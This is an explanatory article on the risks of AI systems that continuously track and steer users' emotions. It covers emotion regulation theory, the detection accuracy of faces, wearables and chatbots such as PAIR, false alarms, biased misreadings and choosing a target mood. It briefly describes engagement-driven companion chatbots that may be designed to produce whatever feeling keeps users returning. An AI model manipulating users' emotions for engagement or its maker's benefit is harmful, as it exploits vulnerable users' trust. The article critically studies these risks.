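# Risks of AI systems that continuously manage users' emotional states

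## What emotion regulation is and how AI systems take part in it

Continuous mood management is the use of an AI system to track a person's emotional state and keep moving it toward a target. The system estimates the person's state, compares it with the target, acts to reduce the difference, and adjusts itself based on the result. It then repeats the cycle, perhaps an hour later, and may continue for months. Few products do all of this, but many do part of it. For example, a chatbot comforts a user after a bad day, a watch suggests a breathing exercise when the wearer's pulse rises, and a playlist changes with the listener's mood.

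Psychologists use the term emotion regulation for anything a person does, or has done to them, that changes which emotions they have, how strongly they feel them, or for how long. Most research on the subject concerns people regulating their own emotions or each other's, but its vocabulary is still the best available for asking when an AI system helps users, and when it makes them dependent on it or serves its maker's interests at their expense.

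### Emotion, mood, valence and arousal

According to Gross and Barrett (2011), psychologists agree that the word "emotion" covers felt experience, outward behaviour such as a facial expression, and bodily changes such as a faster heartbeat. They also agree that emotions are central to any model of the mind, but dispute almost everything else about them. *The Emerging Field of Emotion Regulation*, a review by James Gross (1998), treated emotions as short-lived tendencies to respond, which arise when a person judges that a situation holds an important challenge or opportunity. The parts of an emotion don't always match, as when someone keeps a straight face while their heart pounds. This is a problem for a machine that has access to the face, the words and the pulse but not to the experience.

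A mood lasts longer than an emotion and usually has no particular object. For example, a man may be angry at his brother, or he may be irritable all week at nothing in particular. Gross borrows a psychiatric manual's comparison, in which mood is the emotional climate and emotions are the weather. He distinguishes the two and writes mainly about emotions. A system that runs for months makes this distinction harder to maintain, because each message or prompt acts on the user's current emotion, and together they may shift the user's mood. Theory about episodes that last minutes therefore only partly fits such a system.

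Emotions and moods both vary along two dimensions. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and arousal is how activated or calm the person feels. Excitement and contentment are both pleasant but differ greatly in arousal, as do panic and gloom, which are both unpleasant. Software that records only "good" or "bad" will treat panic and gloom alike, though a panicking person needs calming and a gloomy one probably needs to feel more activated. *From Adolescence to Old Age* (Riediger and Luong, 2015) cites evidence that older adults tend to find high arousal unpleasant even when the feeling is positive, while younger people keep the two dimensions clearly separate.

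### Gross's process model

*Emotion Regulation in Schema Therapy and Dialectical Behavior Therapy* describes an emotion as developing through a sequence of situation, attention, appraisal and response, in which the response often changes the situation and starts the sequence again. Gross's process model groups the ways of regulating an emotion into five families, according to the step at which they act.

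Take a woman who has to give a presentation to her department on Thursday and is dreading it.

- **Choosing the situation.** She swaps places with a colleague who likes presenting, and never has to stand up at all.
- **Changing the situation.** She keeps the slot but brings full notes, and asks a friend to sit in the front row.
- **Directing attention.** Once she is talking, she looks at the people who are nodding and leaves the man with folded arms alone.
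- **Rethinking.** She tells herself that what she feels is excitement that will help her focus. Psychologists call this reappraisal, and the example comes from Kok, in *Emotion Regulation*, an encyclopedia entry.
- **Altering the response.** The anxiety has arrived anyway, so she slows her breathing or makes herself smile.

The earlier families of strategies prevent an emotion or change it as it forms, while breathing exercises act on one that has already begun. Gross describes a continuum from deliberate, effortful control to habits that run without awareness, such as looking away from something upsetting. People use regulation to strengthen, maintain or reduce both pleasant and unpleasant emotions.

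Gross also declined to assume that emotion regulation is good or bad. Ways of thinking that reduce distress may let medical staff do their work, but they can also help people dehumanise an enemy by numbing the empathy that might otherwise interfere with killing. Measuring how well a technique quiets an emotion therefore doesn't show whether quieting it was a good idea, whether the technique is a mental habit or software.

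### Regulating oneself and being regulated

In 1998 Gross reserved the term "emotion regulation" for what people do to their own emotions. He thought it unfortunate to use the same term for influencing other people's emotions, since the motives and goals may be quite different. McRae and Gross (2020), in *Emotion Regulation*, later defined it more broadly as attempts to influence emotions "in ourselves or others". Researchers now call it intrinsic regulation when people regulate their own emotions, and extrinsic regulation when someone else, such as a friend or a therapist, does it for them.

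Whether a machine can regulate someone's emotions depends on the definition. In *People with higher relationship satisfaction use more humor, valuing, and receptive listening*, Walker, Pinkus and colleagues (2023) use a strict definition, which requires the regulator to have the goal of influencing the other person's emotions. This separates regulation from processes such as emotional contagion, where one person catches another's mood. Whether a language model has such goals is debatable, so a definition based on effects is more practical for judging risk. Under that definition, a system regulates users' emotions if its behavior reliably changes them and its training rewards some of those changes over others. Such a system has a target state, meaning the emotional state it steers users toward. The designers may have stated that target openly, or the reward may only imply it.

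People can also regulate their own emotions by having someone else regulate them, as the presenter does when she phones her sister on Wednesday night because she knows her sister will calm her down. Much chatbot use looks like this. Briones-Llamoctanta, Pacheco-Cavero and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of the AI-assisted psychoemotional regulation scale (ERP-IA-6)*, treat AI as an external scaffold that helps a person name a feeling, put thoughts in order or reinterpret an event. They built a six-item questionnaire around that idea with 538 Peruvian adults, and deliberately left out questions on dependence and attachment, which they regard as separate. High scores mean that people feel supported, but the scale does not measure whether the support worked. The scaffold idea fits well when the user decides when to ask and what for, but much less well when the system picks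 the moment, the method and the target.

A method that works well on one's own emotions may also fail on someone else's. Walker and colleagues asked 277 people which of eight methods they use to make a romantic partner feel better. Telling partners how much they matter was the strongest predictor of the respondents' own satisfaction with the relationship, followed by humour and then receptive listening. Encouraging the partner to rethink the situation did not significantly predict satisfaction once the analysis accounted for the other methods, even though rethinking is among the better ways to regulate one's own emotions. One suggested explanation is that partners hear it as a lecture on their feelings. The data came from a single survey of the people doing the regulating, so they are weak evidence of how the partners felt. Still, the methods that best predicted satisfaction resemble what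 people get from chatbots. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions and traced the support that users described to validation, reflective prompting and companionship.

Human helpers can benefit as well. *Understanding the benefits of extrinsic emotion regulation in depression* (Massarwe and Cohen, 2023) reviews studies in which people who often helped strangers rethink their troubles over three weeks showed fewer depressive symptoms afterwards and used the same technique more on themselves. Some kinds of helping were exhausting, so helpers do not always benefit. But when people turn to an AI system instead of a friend, the friend presumably loses this practice, and the AI system has no use for it.

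### Feeling better and having a useful emotion

People regulate their emotions to feel better, but also for other reasons. A tenant may want to stay angry until a call with the landlord is over, and a student may want to stay worried enough to keep revising. Psychologists call the wish to feel more pleasant or less unpleasant emotion pro-hedonic, and the opposite wish contra-hedonic or counter-hedonic.

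Riediger and Luong describe a project that recorded such wishes as they occurred, using experience sampling, a method that asks people several times a day how they feel. Mobile phones signalled participants, who ranged from adolescents to people in old age, at random times of day. At each signal, they reported whether they wanted to dampen, enhance, maintain or leave alone each of several feelings. Most wishes were pro-hedonic at every age, but adolescents reported counter-hedonic wishes more often than older participants did.

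Riediger and Luong suggest that people may want to stay upset because the emotion is useful, or because they have mixed feelings, as when they hold on to sadness because they enjoy part of it. So an AI system cannot infer why a user wants to stay upset from the wish alone. When unpleasant emotions are actually useful is a question for research on which emotions people aim for.

### The loop

Gross later extended his model to cover how people decide whether to regulate their emotions. As Riediger and Luong explain it, a person compares the emotion they perceive in themselves with how they would like to feel in that situation. They try to close the gap if it exceeds some threshold, and otherwise leave the emotion alone or stop trying to change it. Ochsner (2014) describes the same cycle more generally as perception, valuation and action, which repeat as each action changes the world. Someone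 who helps another person regulate their emotions goes through similar stages. In Massarwe and Cohen's account, the helper infers the other person's state, sets a goal, selects a strategy, carries it out, and then monitors whether to switch or stop.

An automated version needs only a little notation. Let sₜ be the user's actual emotional state at time t, eₜ the system's estimate of it, g the target state and aₜ the action. One turn of the loop runs as follows:

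1. Estimate: form eₜ from whatever evidence of sₜ the system can collect.
2. Compare: compute the gap, dₜ = g − eₜ.
3. Act: if the gap is large enough, choose aₜ by some rule p.
4. Observe: the user moves to a next state, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, wₜ), where wₜ stands for everything else going on in the user's life, and the system forms a new estimate, eₜ₊₁.
5. Adjust: change p so that actions which seemed to shrink the gap become more likely.

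Suppose an app scores mood from −5 to +5, aims for +1, and acts when its estimate is more than 2 points from that target. On Wednesday night it estimates the presenter's mood at −3, a gap of 4, so it sends her a message suggesting that nerves can sharpen a talk. An hour later the estimate is 0, a gap of 1, so the app does nothing more. Her sister called during that hour, but the app cannot observe the call, which is part of wₜ, so its rule attributes the three-point gain to messages of this kind.

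The notation shows two more weak points. First, the loop uses only the estimate eₜ, never the actual state sₜ. An app that mistakes quiet concentration for gloom will intervene because of that mistake, then judge the result using the same faulty method. Second, a rule that aims at a fixed point requires lowering a mood that is above the target as well as raising one that is below it. If the presenter comes home on Thursday at +5, the gap is −4, and a system that followed the rule exactly would try to bring her mood down. No sensible designer would want that, which is a reason to ask what exactly a product counts as its target.

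A single comforting conversation already involves a small feedback loop, in which a friend watches the other person's face and tries something different if the first approach fails. But the friend's aim lapses when the evening ends, and someone has to start the next conversation. In continuous mood management, the aim g stays in force, p retains what has been learned, and the system can start the conversation itself. Riediger and Luong point out that people sometimes regulate their emotions to keep a state they are already in because they expect to lose it. Similarly, software that predicts a Sunday-evening slump could act before the user feels anything. An action too small to matter once may also have an effect when it is repeated over several hundred turns.

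### Existing systems, by how much of the loop they close

General-purpose chatbots manage users' emotions the least continuously, because the user usually starts the exchange and, without a memory feature, little carries over to the next one. Huang and colleagues stress that nobody designed these systems for emotional support, and that people come to them because they are always available, anonymous and free of the obligations of confiding in a friend.

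People use companion chatbots mainly for company, affection or emotional support. These chatbots typically keep a history of the user and adapt to it. Commentators cited by Huang and colleagues describe the chatbots' design as highly personalised and driven by engagement, so they may in effect be designed to produce whatever feeling brings the user back.

Therapy chatbots have a stated goal, such as reducing anxiety, and usually use structured material like guided coping strategies or exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. Researchers at Reichman University tested one such chatbot, Kai, with about 1,000 distressed Israeli students. When the exercises are fixed in advance, the chatbot adjusts little to the user's emotional state.

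Wearable-linked coaches can act before the user types anything. When a sensor detects bodily signs of stress, the app can send a just-in-time intervention, which is brief help delivered when the data suggest that the person needs it and can use it. *Theoretically-Based Emotion Regulation Strategies Using a Mobile App and Wearable Sensor* was a feasibility study of one such app and sensor for homeless adolescent mothers, and its design drew on Gross's extended model.

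Adaptive music and lighting systems can run the whole feedback loop without words, by changing a track or the colour of a lamp and then checking the user's heart rate or behaviour. Brain stimulation that responds to symptoms has the most direct feedback loop. An implanted device records brain activity and delivers an electrical pulse when it detects a pattern that accompanies the patient's illness. Clinicians choose the patients and set the limits, so this treatment is more closely supervised than any consumer product.

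The order is rough, because a product's place in it can change as soon as its maker adds memory or a sensor. Briones-Llamoctanta and colleagues point to work on automated regulation that combines several sensors with a language model, which would give a chatbot the same readings as a wearable coach. The systems also act at different points in Gross's sequence. A chatbot mostly influences what users pay attention to and how they think about their situation, and can change the situation itself only by giving advice. Lamps and music change the situation directly, while breathing prompts and brain stimulation act on the emotional response.

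### How many people use AI for emotional support

The best recent figures for young people come from a nationally representative American survey, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026). HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of those aged 12 to 21 had used AI chatbots for mental health advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, compared with 13.1% in a RAND survey a year earlier. The 19.2% represents about 8.2 million people and is close to the share who report receiving counselling.

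For adults, the preprint *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support* reports that 29.3% of 584 respondents had used AI for mental health support. All 584 already used generative AI, so the share of all adults must be lower. Blizovsky (2026), in a Hebrew article on the survey, adds that the respondents lived in Israel and that the 29.3% had turned to AI for support at least once. Gawel (2026) reported in November on the matching study in the journal *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*, under the headline *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, which rounds the figure up.

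Figures on how many people have used AI at least once don't show how many use it every day, so figures on frequency are more informative. Nearly 43% of the young American users in HealthDay's account seek advice at least monthly, or roughly 8% of everyone in the age group. Ueda-Ballmer (2026), in *AI Is Changing How People Seek Mental Health Support*, reports that about one in three young adults in a recent study had discussed mental health problems with AI. Most did so occasionally, but about 6% of respondents were heavy users who regularly spent hours at it. These percentages come from different questions and different groups, so they show only the order of magnitude.

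Use also rises with distress. *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support* found that use reached 47.0% among adults in severe distress, and that distress predicted use better than any other factor measured. People who tend to avoid closeness were less likely to turn to AI, even after accounting for their distress. Among the young Americans who turn to it, 63% have told nobody about it.

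## How accurately systems read a user's emotions

A system that misreads a user's mood will act on the mistake and misjudge the result. A system's apparent accuracy depends on the signal it uses, how much data it has about the individual user, and what researchers count as the right answer.

Many laboratory studies label people's emotions according to the stimulus, so anyone who has just watched a sad film is labelled sad. *Take it Personally* (Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski, 2026) argues that models trained this way often learn to recognise the stimulus instead of the person's experience. Many text benchmarks rely on outside readers to infer a writer's emotion. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) tests language models against emotions that the writers disclosed themselves, which is closer to what a system that manages moods needs. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of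 Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) found that the models' ratings of emotional stimuli agree closely with people's. But a model can correctly predict how sad most people would find a funeral and still fail to detect that a particular user felt mainly relief.

Self-report also has faults. People use rating scales differently, and Kunc and colleagues point out that someone might give the top score to finding five dollars in the street and later to winning the lottery. But there is no better standard for a private experience, and the main studies of phones, watches and chatbots in daily life all use self-report.

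### What each signal can show

A person's words carry the most information about why they feel as they do. If a woman writes that her best friend forgot her birthday, a language model can infer disappointment without her naming it. Words are less reliable for judging how strong a feeling is. Someone who writes "I'm furious" may be shaking or already half laughing about it. Users can also leave out whatever they don't want to discuss.

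A speaker's pitch, loudness and pace change with arousal, but software that turns speech into text before analysing it discards them. Even when software analyses the sound itself, accuracy drops significantly as the number of emotions it must distinguish increases, according to the review *Foundation of Affective Computing and Interaction* (2025).

Heart rate and skin response (a change in the skin's electrical conductance when the sweat glands become active) mostly reflect arousal. They give little indication of valence, because fear and delight can both raise the pulse, as can climbing stairs. The presenter's watch might show similar readings on Thursday whether she was panicking or enjoying herself. The review mentions a sensor shirt that used heart signals to tell five emotional states apart with 56.9% accuracy, which is better than the 20% expected from guessing if the states were equally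 common.

### The dispute over faces

The longest argument has been about reading emotions from faces. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, described how widely people assumed that each emotion has its own facial expression. Microsoft sold software based on that assumption, and American security agencies tried to stop terrorists by training staff to look for such expressions.

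Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence on whether facial movements reveal anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They assessed reliability, which is how consistently people make a given face when they feel the emotion, and specificity, which is how rarely they make that face when they don't. People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but they often show anger in other ways, and they also scowl for reasons that have nothing to do with emotion. The researchers concluded that facial movements are not reliable or specific enough, across situations, people and cultures, to diagnose what anyone is feeling.

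Some later evidence supports the view that facial expressions reveal emotion. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* recorded reactions to 2,185 evocative videos in North America, Europe and Japan. When responses to each video were averaged across viewers, facial expressions predicted reported experience very accurately, and facial movements had largely the same meaning across the cultures. However, individuals differed greatly, and many expressions were subtler in Japan. These findings are largely compatible with the opposing view, because averaging over many viewers cancels out individual differences. That helps someone who wants to know whether a film is funny, but a system managing one user's mood has only that person's face to read.

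Results for single faces are much weaker, especially when people are not posing. *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* cites a meta-analysis in which more than 75% of spontaneous expressions of the six basic emotions did not match the textbook pattern. Human observers typically classify such expressions correctly 15 to 65% of the time, and software 50 to 70%. *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews* reports that in validation, the commercial product AFFDEX was 73% accurate on valence for pictures of standard expressions but 55% accurate for video of moving faces. Most face research has used posed expressions, which Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) criticize in *Faking It Isn't Making It*. The accuracy a vendor quotes may therefore come from tests on posed expressions, which are easier to classify.

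Positive emotions are also hard to read from the face. In *More than just smiling*, Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) filmed 163 Dutch speakers telling stories about times they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. Smiling was a distinguishing feature of only eight, including amusement and elation. Five, including awe and admiration, had no distinctive facial action. The software also had trouble identifying the facial actions themselves, agreeing acceptably with a trained human coder on only 10 of the 25 it scores. The study used only one human coder, so some of the disagreement may not be due to software errors.

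In another experiment, *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, people on video calls reported clearly different levels of anger, sadness and joy across the conditions designed to produce those emotions. Software that analysed their faces found no significant difference in facial anger or sadness. It did find differences in facial joy, but the angry speakers scored about as high on it as the joyful ones. An app relying only on a camera could have mistaken the angry speakers for joyful ones.

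### Phones and watches in daily life

Laboratory scores for wearables can also mislead. *From Stress to Affect* (2026) acknowledges that its results on a standard laboratory stress dataset may partly reflect the test protocol, because a model can learn to recognise the stages of an experiment. Two 2026 studies avoided this problem by following people through ordinary weeks.

*EmoPhone* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) collected phone and Fitbit data from 282 students at a Korean university over three annual rounds of roughly four weeks each. The students answered 53,139 short questionnaires about their feelings at the time. The study then tested how well models could distinguish high moments from low ones for valence, arousal, stress and how much the questionnaire had disturbed the student's activity. It measured this by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen high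 moment above a randomly chosen low one. Guessing gives an AUROC of .50, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1.

The best models scored an average of .60 when they had earlier data from the same students, .57 for new students in the same round and .54 for students in a different round. Scores for stress, which many wearables are marketed as detecting, fell furthest, from .63 to .53. The rounds also differed in sensors and questionnaires, so the drop can't be attributed to the passing of time alone. In the final round, anger was the easiest of the specific emotions to predict (.67) and feeling depressed was the hardest (.55), although detecting low mood would presumably matter most for a system that manages mood.

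Kunc and colleagues tried to detect intense emotion using only the optical pulse signal from a smartwatch. They first trained a model on more than two million ten-second recordings from 22 people and confirmed that it could recognise physical activity well. They then tested whether it could detect intense emotion at 3,066 moments in the daily lives of 24 other people. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the fully retrained model scored .46 for people it had no data on, the same as random guessing. Models trained only on a person's own earlier days scored .54, compared with .49 for guessing. A watch-based app is therefore likely to be least accurate with a new user, and it can improve only if that user keeps labelling their own feelings.

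### PAIR: a nearly complete loop in daily use

Language models have an advantage over watches, because users tell them what happened. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, tested this advantage in a system that carries out almost the whole loop. PAIR (Perceptual Affective Inference and Regulation) is a chatbot with a voice, an animated face and coloured lighting on screen. A session runs as follows:

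1. The user describes an event by typing or speaking. PAIR converts speech to text and discards the sound.
2. A small language model decides whether the event has one component or several, and picks one of two reasoning prompts to match.
3. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.8, works out what the event meant to the user: what they wanted, what they expected, how reality differed, and whether they can cope. It also has an interview from the first day, one event that the user rated as an example, and a 150-word memory of earlier sessions.
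4. The model estimates valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control the person feels) from 1 to 9, along with how intense the emotion is and how controllable the situation is.
5. Intensity and controllability suggest a strategy from Gross's model. By default, PAIR suggests changing the situation for mild feelings about something controllable, and rethinking for mild feelings about something uncontrollable. For intense feelings it suggests redirecting attention if the situation is controllable, and altering the response, for example by breathing slowly, if it is not.
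6. A conversation of about ten turns explores the event, acknowledges the feeling and then offers a concrete step.
7. The model estimates the user's state again, and each evening a summary of errors, corrections and results goes into the memory.

The timing of the event can override the defaults. The presenter's dread on Wednesday night is intense and she still has some control, so the default would be to redirect her attention. But because the talk hasn't happened yet, PAIR might instead suggest that she prepare notes.

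Nineteen American adults aged 18 to 33 used PAIR for 14 days and completed 1,093 sessions, most of them under three minutes long. Five others dropped out. Participants rated their own feelings before and after each conversation and never saw the system's numbers. Quan and colleagues had described the same deployment a month earlier, in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026). Both papers report the same participants, sessions and 10,953 conversation turns, so they are evidence from one study. The only notable difference is the valence correlation, which is .67 in the September paper and .68 in the October one.

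| PAIR's estimate | Average error before conversation (points) | Correlation with self-report before | Average error after (points) | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 1.20 | .68 | 1.12 | .61 |
| Dominance | 1.30 | .54 | 1.19 | .50 |
| Arousal | 1.65 | .24 | 1.96 | .18 |

For valence, this result is much better than that of the watches, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. Most of the improvement over simpler text analysis comes from the language model itself. Averaging the emotional scores of individual words gave an error of 1.68 and a correlation of .32, compared with 1.33 and .64 for Claude without the special reasoning prompts and 1.20 and .68 for the full system. The correlations pool all the sessions, so some of the agreement may come from identifying which participants are generally cheerful rather than from tracking changes in one person's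 mood.

PAIR was less accurate at judging arousal. When Quan and colleagues reduced the scale to low or high, PAIR agreed with users 62% of the time, against 55% expected by chance. Eight participants said that it recognised the kind of emotion they felt but misjudged how strong it was. These errors matter in practice because intensity helps to determine which strategy PAIR offers, and panic and gloom need opposite treatment.

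#### Changes in mood

On average, participants' valence rose by 0.53 points during a session, and the change depended heavily on how they felt at the start.

| State at the start | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious (unpleasant, high arousal) | +1.88 | −0.55 |
| Dejected (unpleasant, low arousal) | +1.21 | +0.78 |
| Excited (pleasant, high arousal) | +0.16 | +0.07 |
| Calm (pleasant, low arousal) | +0.30 | +0.91 |

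Anxious users rated themselves calmer after their sessions and dejected users more energetic, but there was no control group, and at least part of this pattern would appear without any help. People who rate themselves at an unusually low moment tend to score closer to their average the next time, simply because the first score was extreme. The same effect should pull very high scores down, and valence did fall slightly, by 0.11 points, in sessions that began at 7 or above. Describing the problem may also have helped. One participant said that writing a problem down made it feel smaller, which a paper diary could have done for her. The second rating also came straight after a conversation designed to make the user feel better, which may have influenced the answer. The gains therefore can't show that PAIR's advice improved anyone's mood, or that any improvement lasted past the rating. A comparison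 with unguided journaling would help show whether the advice had an effect.

Average gains by strategy ranged from 0.37 points for redirecting attention to 0.67 for changing the situation, but a test on each participant's averages found no differences between strategies beyond what chance could explain. PAIR chose strategies to suit the circumstances, so each may have worked best where PAIR used it, but the study provides no evidence that this elaborate matching was worth the effort.

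PAIR's estimates would also have been a poor guide to its own effects, because its average error was larger than the average change in valence it had to detect. Its estimates of arousal were 0.13 points too low on average before the conversation and 1.10 points too low afterwards. The published averages therefore imply that PAIR's estimates showed users calming down by about 0.6 points, when users reported becoming 0.3 points more activated. A system that learned from those estimates would have wrongly treated its conversations as calming.

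#### Feeling understood

Participants rated PAIR's understanding at 5.45 out of 7 on average, and these ratings had almost no relationship to the size of its numerical errors. They felt understood when it asked follow-up questions and acknowledged the emotion before giving advice. The ratings varied little, with 96% at 5 or higher, so a weak relationship could have gone undetected. Still, a company that checks its system's accuracy by asking users whether they feel understood is probably measuring how considerately the system converses.

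Valence rose slightly more when users felt understood. In sessions where users typed a correction, it fell by 0.27 points on average, while in other sessions it rose by 0.56. Many of the 37 corrections that concerned a fault in PAIR were about the situation, an error in its memory, or the kind of help the user wanted, rather than about emotion.

Two weeks of memory did not measurably improve PAIR's valence estimates. Twelve participants said PAIR forgot things, and nine said their corrections did not last or that they gave up making them. Even so, PAIR's helpfulness ratings rose slightly over that time. When PAIR asked whether people had followed earlier advice, they reported a good result in 24 of 44 answers and said they hadn't tried it in eight. Whether they followed the advice depended partly on whether it was feasible. One participant, for example, could not get the matcha that PAIR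 suggested at five in the morning. Four people called PAIR a friend, and one said she missed it on day 15.

### Acting on every alert

PAIR's users opened more than half of the sessions themselves and the rest were scheduled check-ins, so PAIR never had to detect from sensor data when someone needed help. A system that monitors users continuously has to do this, and in most of the moments it examines, the user won't need help.

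Suppose a watch checks its wearer 50 times a day and help is warranted on five of those occasions. Its detector has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it detects 80% of the occasions that warrant help, or four of the five. Its specificity is also 80%, meaning that it correctly gives no alert on 80% of the other 45 occasions, which leaves nine false alarms. Four of the day's 13 alerts, or 31%, are therefore correct.

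If the system acts on every alert, its wearer receives nine unnecessary interventions a day, or 63 a week, and the system still misses one moment that matters each day. The share of alerts that are correct falls as the person gets better, and would be about 8% in a good week with one such moment a day instead of five. Increasing specificity to 95% in the original example raises that share to 64%, but a stricter threshold usually means missing more of the moments that matter.

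An 80/80 detector is also far better than anything Zhang and colleagues found in daily life. If a detector had their average score of .60, and its scores for both kinds of moment followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 31% of the moments that warrant help at 80% specificity. It would send fewer than two correct alerts a day and the same nine false ones, so about 15% of its alerts would be right, compared with 10% for alerts sent at random. This calculation is only a rough guide, because high and low moments in that study were not the same as moments when a user did or didn't need help.

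The harm from a false alarm therefore depends largely on what the system does next. A faint buzz that the wearer can ignore does little harm. Telling a contented person that they seem upset does more, as does changing the music or cancelling a meeting on their behalf. A false alarm can also look like a success, because the wearer was fine all along and the next reading will probably confirm it. Asking "Is now a bad time?" before acting would filter out many mistakes, but 13 such questions a day would also be a nuisance.

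### Uneven errors and users who adapt

A system's average accuracy doesn't show which users it misreads. In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) showed emotional videos to Korean adults and analysed the faces of 148 of them. During the joyful clips, women showed stronger positive expressions than men, though both reported similar joy. A system that judges happiness by the size of a smile would rate the men as less happy. During the sad clips, women reported more sadness than men, but their faces showed no corresponding difference.

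Choi and colleagues also checked faces that had produced suspiciously high scores and found that the software had mistaken eyebrow shape or make-up for sadness, naturally large eyes for fear, and the resting shape of some people's lips for disgust. They left those people out of the analysis, but a consumer product can't exclude users in this way. Older users face a similar problem, according to *Remembering past emotions*, because software can mistake wrinkles for expressions and because glasses hide part of the face.

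Pulse sensors may be less accurate for some people. Kunc and colleagues excluded people with a body mass index of 30 or more because the signal degrades, and they warn that optical sensors can work less well on darker skin. They also studied only people without cardiovascular disease or mental disorders, and advise people with these conditions not to use systems trained on healthy volunteers. PAIR's study likewise excluded anyone in psychological or psychiatric treatment. Accuracy is therefore least certain for some of the people who rely most on AI, since those in severe distress are the most likely to turn to it for support.

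When the errors follow a stereotype, they are unfair as well as inaccurate. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco et al., 2026) uses the term "emotional injustice" for persistent misreading that treats some groups' feelings as less legitimate. It suggests that people who expect to be misread this way may start to censor what they express, or even what they let themselves feel.

There is evidence that people adjust how they appear to these systems at work, where an employer can act on the reading. Nazanin Andalibi's *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (Interactions, 2025) describes a survey of 395 American adults. Some expected that trying to make an emotion-reading system see them favourably would distract them and hurt their performance. Job seekers who had been through automated video interviews worried about having to display emotions unnaturally and about women being expected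 to smile more. The European Union has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and education, except for medical and safety uses.

Nine of PAIR's 19 users changed how they wrote or spoke to it, even though they had no employer to impress. One softened her wording because PAIR kept exaggerating her feelings, while another learned to state her emotions outright because it kept underrating them. Others wrote less, and the opening descriptions shrank by about 3% a day. Some had found a quicker way to get what they wanted, and at least one had tired of repetitive advice. After two weeks, the text that reaches the model is therefore partly shaped by the model's earlier mistakes. If the readings seem to improve, the reason may be that the user has learned, and one participant said she couldn't tell whether she or PAIR had got better at it.

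## Choosing how the user should feel

Even a system that read feelings perfectly would need a target state, and the easiest one to adopt is higher valence, meaning more pleasant feelings. Users can rate their valence in a second or two, language models estimate it better than they estimate arousal, and most people want to feel better most of the time. Higher valence is often a good target, but it fails when an unpleasant feeling is useful to the user, because a valence score doesn't measure usefulness.

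### What unpleasant emotions are for

Unpleasant emotions have different causes and lead people to do different things. People feel fear when they see a threat, and they leave, hide or prepare. Anger follows what looks like an injustice. *Computer says "No"* (Curry and Cercas Curry, 2022) gives the example of a boss who refuses someone a deserved promotion because of their gender, and a colleague whose anger leads to a letter of complaint. Sadness follows a loss, and people may only then realise how much they valued what they lost. People feel guilty when they think they have wronged someone, and guilt often leads them to apologise or make amends.

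Valence and arousal don't capture these differences. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and usually high in arousal, yet one theory predicts that people prone to fear judge risks pessimistically and people prone to anger judge them optimistically. *Associations of fear, anger, happiness and hope with risk judgments* (2025) repeated the original experiments with 780 Americans. The prediction held for optimism about risk in general, but not for how people judged negative events or which risks they preferred to take.

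The most useful kind of help also seems to depend on the emotion. Shu et al. (2021) asked people to write about something that made them anxious or sad, and recruited others to reply with help. They predicted that anxious people would benefit more from help with changing the situation and sad people from help with rethinking it, because people can still avert a threat but can't undo a loss. Two studies supported the prediction. If a system's only goal is to make users feel more positive, that goal does not distinguish anxiety from sadness.

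People sometimes seek out an unpleasant emotion because they expect to need it. The psychologist Maya Tamir and two colleagues tested this in an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Upside of Anger*. They told participants they would play either a shooting game, where the main aim was to kill enemies, or a non-confrontational game. Participants then rated how much they would like to do various activities before playing, such as listening to angry, exciting or neutral music. Those expecting the shooting game preferred activities that would make them angrier, but showed no such preference for activities that would only excite them. Anger also improved performance in the shooting game, but not in the other game.

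Later experiments used negotiations instead of games. In two studies, Tamir and Ford, in *When feeling bad is expected to be good*, found that people were more likely to try to increase their anger before a negotiation if they meant to confront the other person than if they meant to collaborate. Tamir, Ford and Gilliam, in *Evidence for utilitarian motives in emotion regulation*, found that people preparing for a confrontation thought anger would be more useful to them, but were motivated to increase it only if they also expected payment for doing well, so they were apparently treating anger as a tool. Tamir and Ford (2012) report that regulating emotions to suit the task improved performance both face to face and in computer games.

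These results show that the more pleasant state is not always the more useful one, or the one people want. A mood app that cheered up the players before the shooting game would have scored well on a measure of how pleasant they felt, while making them play worse. However, the tasks were short and artificial, and playing a shooting game better is very different from having a better life.

### Accepting bad feelings and prizing good ones

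Aiming to make a user feel more positive might be wrong even for someone whose only aim is to feel better, because trying to feel good can make it harder to do so. The evidence comes from research on accepting unpleasant feelings and on placing a high value on happiness.

Ford, Lam and colleagues (2017), in *The Psychological Health Benefits of Accepting Negative Emotions and Thoughts*, studied people who tend to accept bad feelings as natural events instead of judging them. Among 1,003 students, those who did this more had better psychological health on every measure, including fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety. The researchers also asked 156 women to give a three-minute speech to a camera about their qualifications for a job. The more accepting women reported somewhat less negative emotion during the speech (a small correlation of −.20) and just as much positive emotion. In a third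 study, 222 people kept diaries for two weeks. The more accepting ones felt less negative emotion during everyday stress, which statistically accounted for their better psychological health six months later.

Accepting a feeling is different from accepting the situation behind it. For example, a person can accept being angry at a landlord and still refuse to pay for the broken boiler. Ford and colleagues measured both kinds of acceptance among the students and found no relationship between them. Accepting situations also did not predict psychological health.

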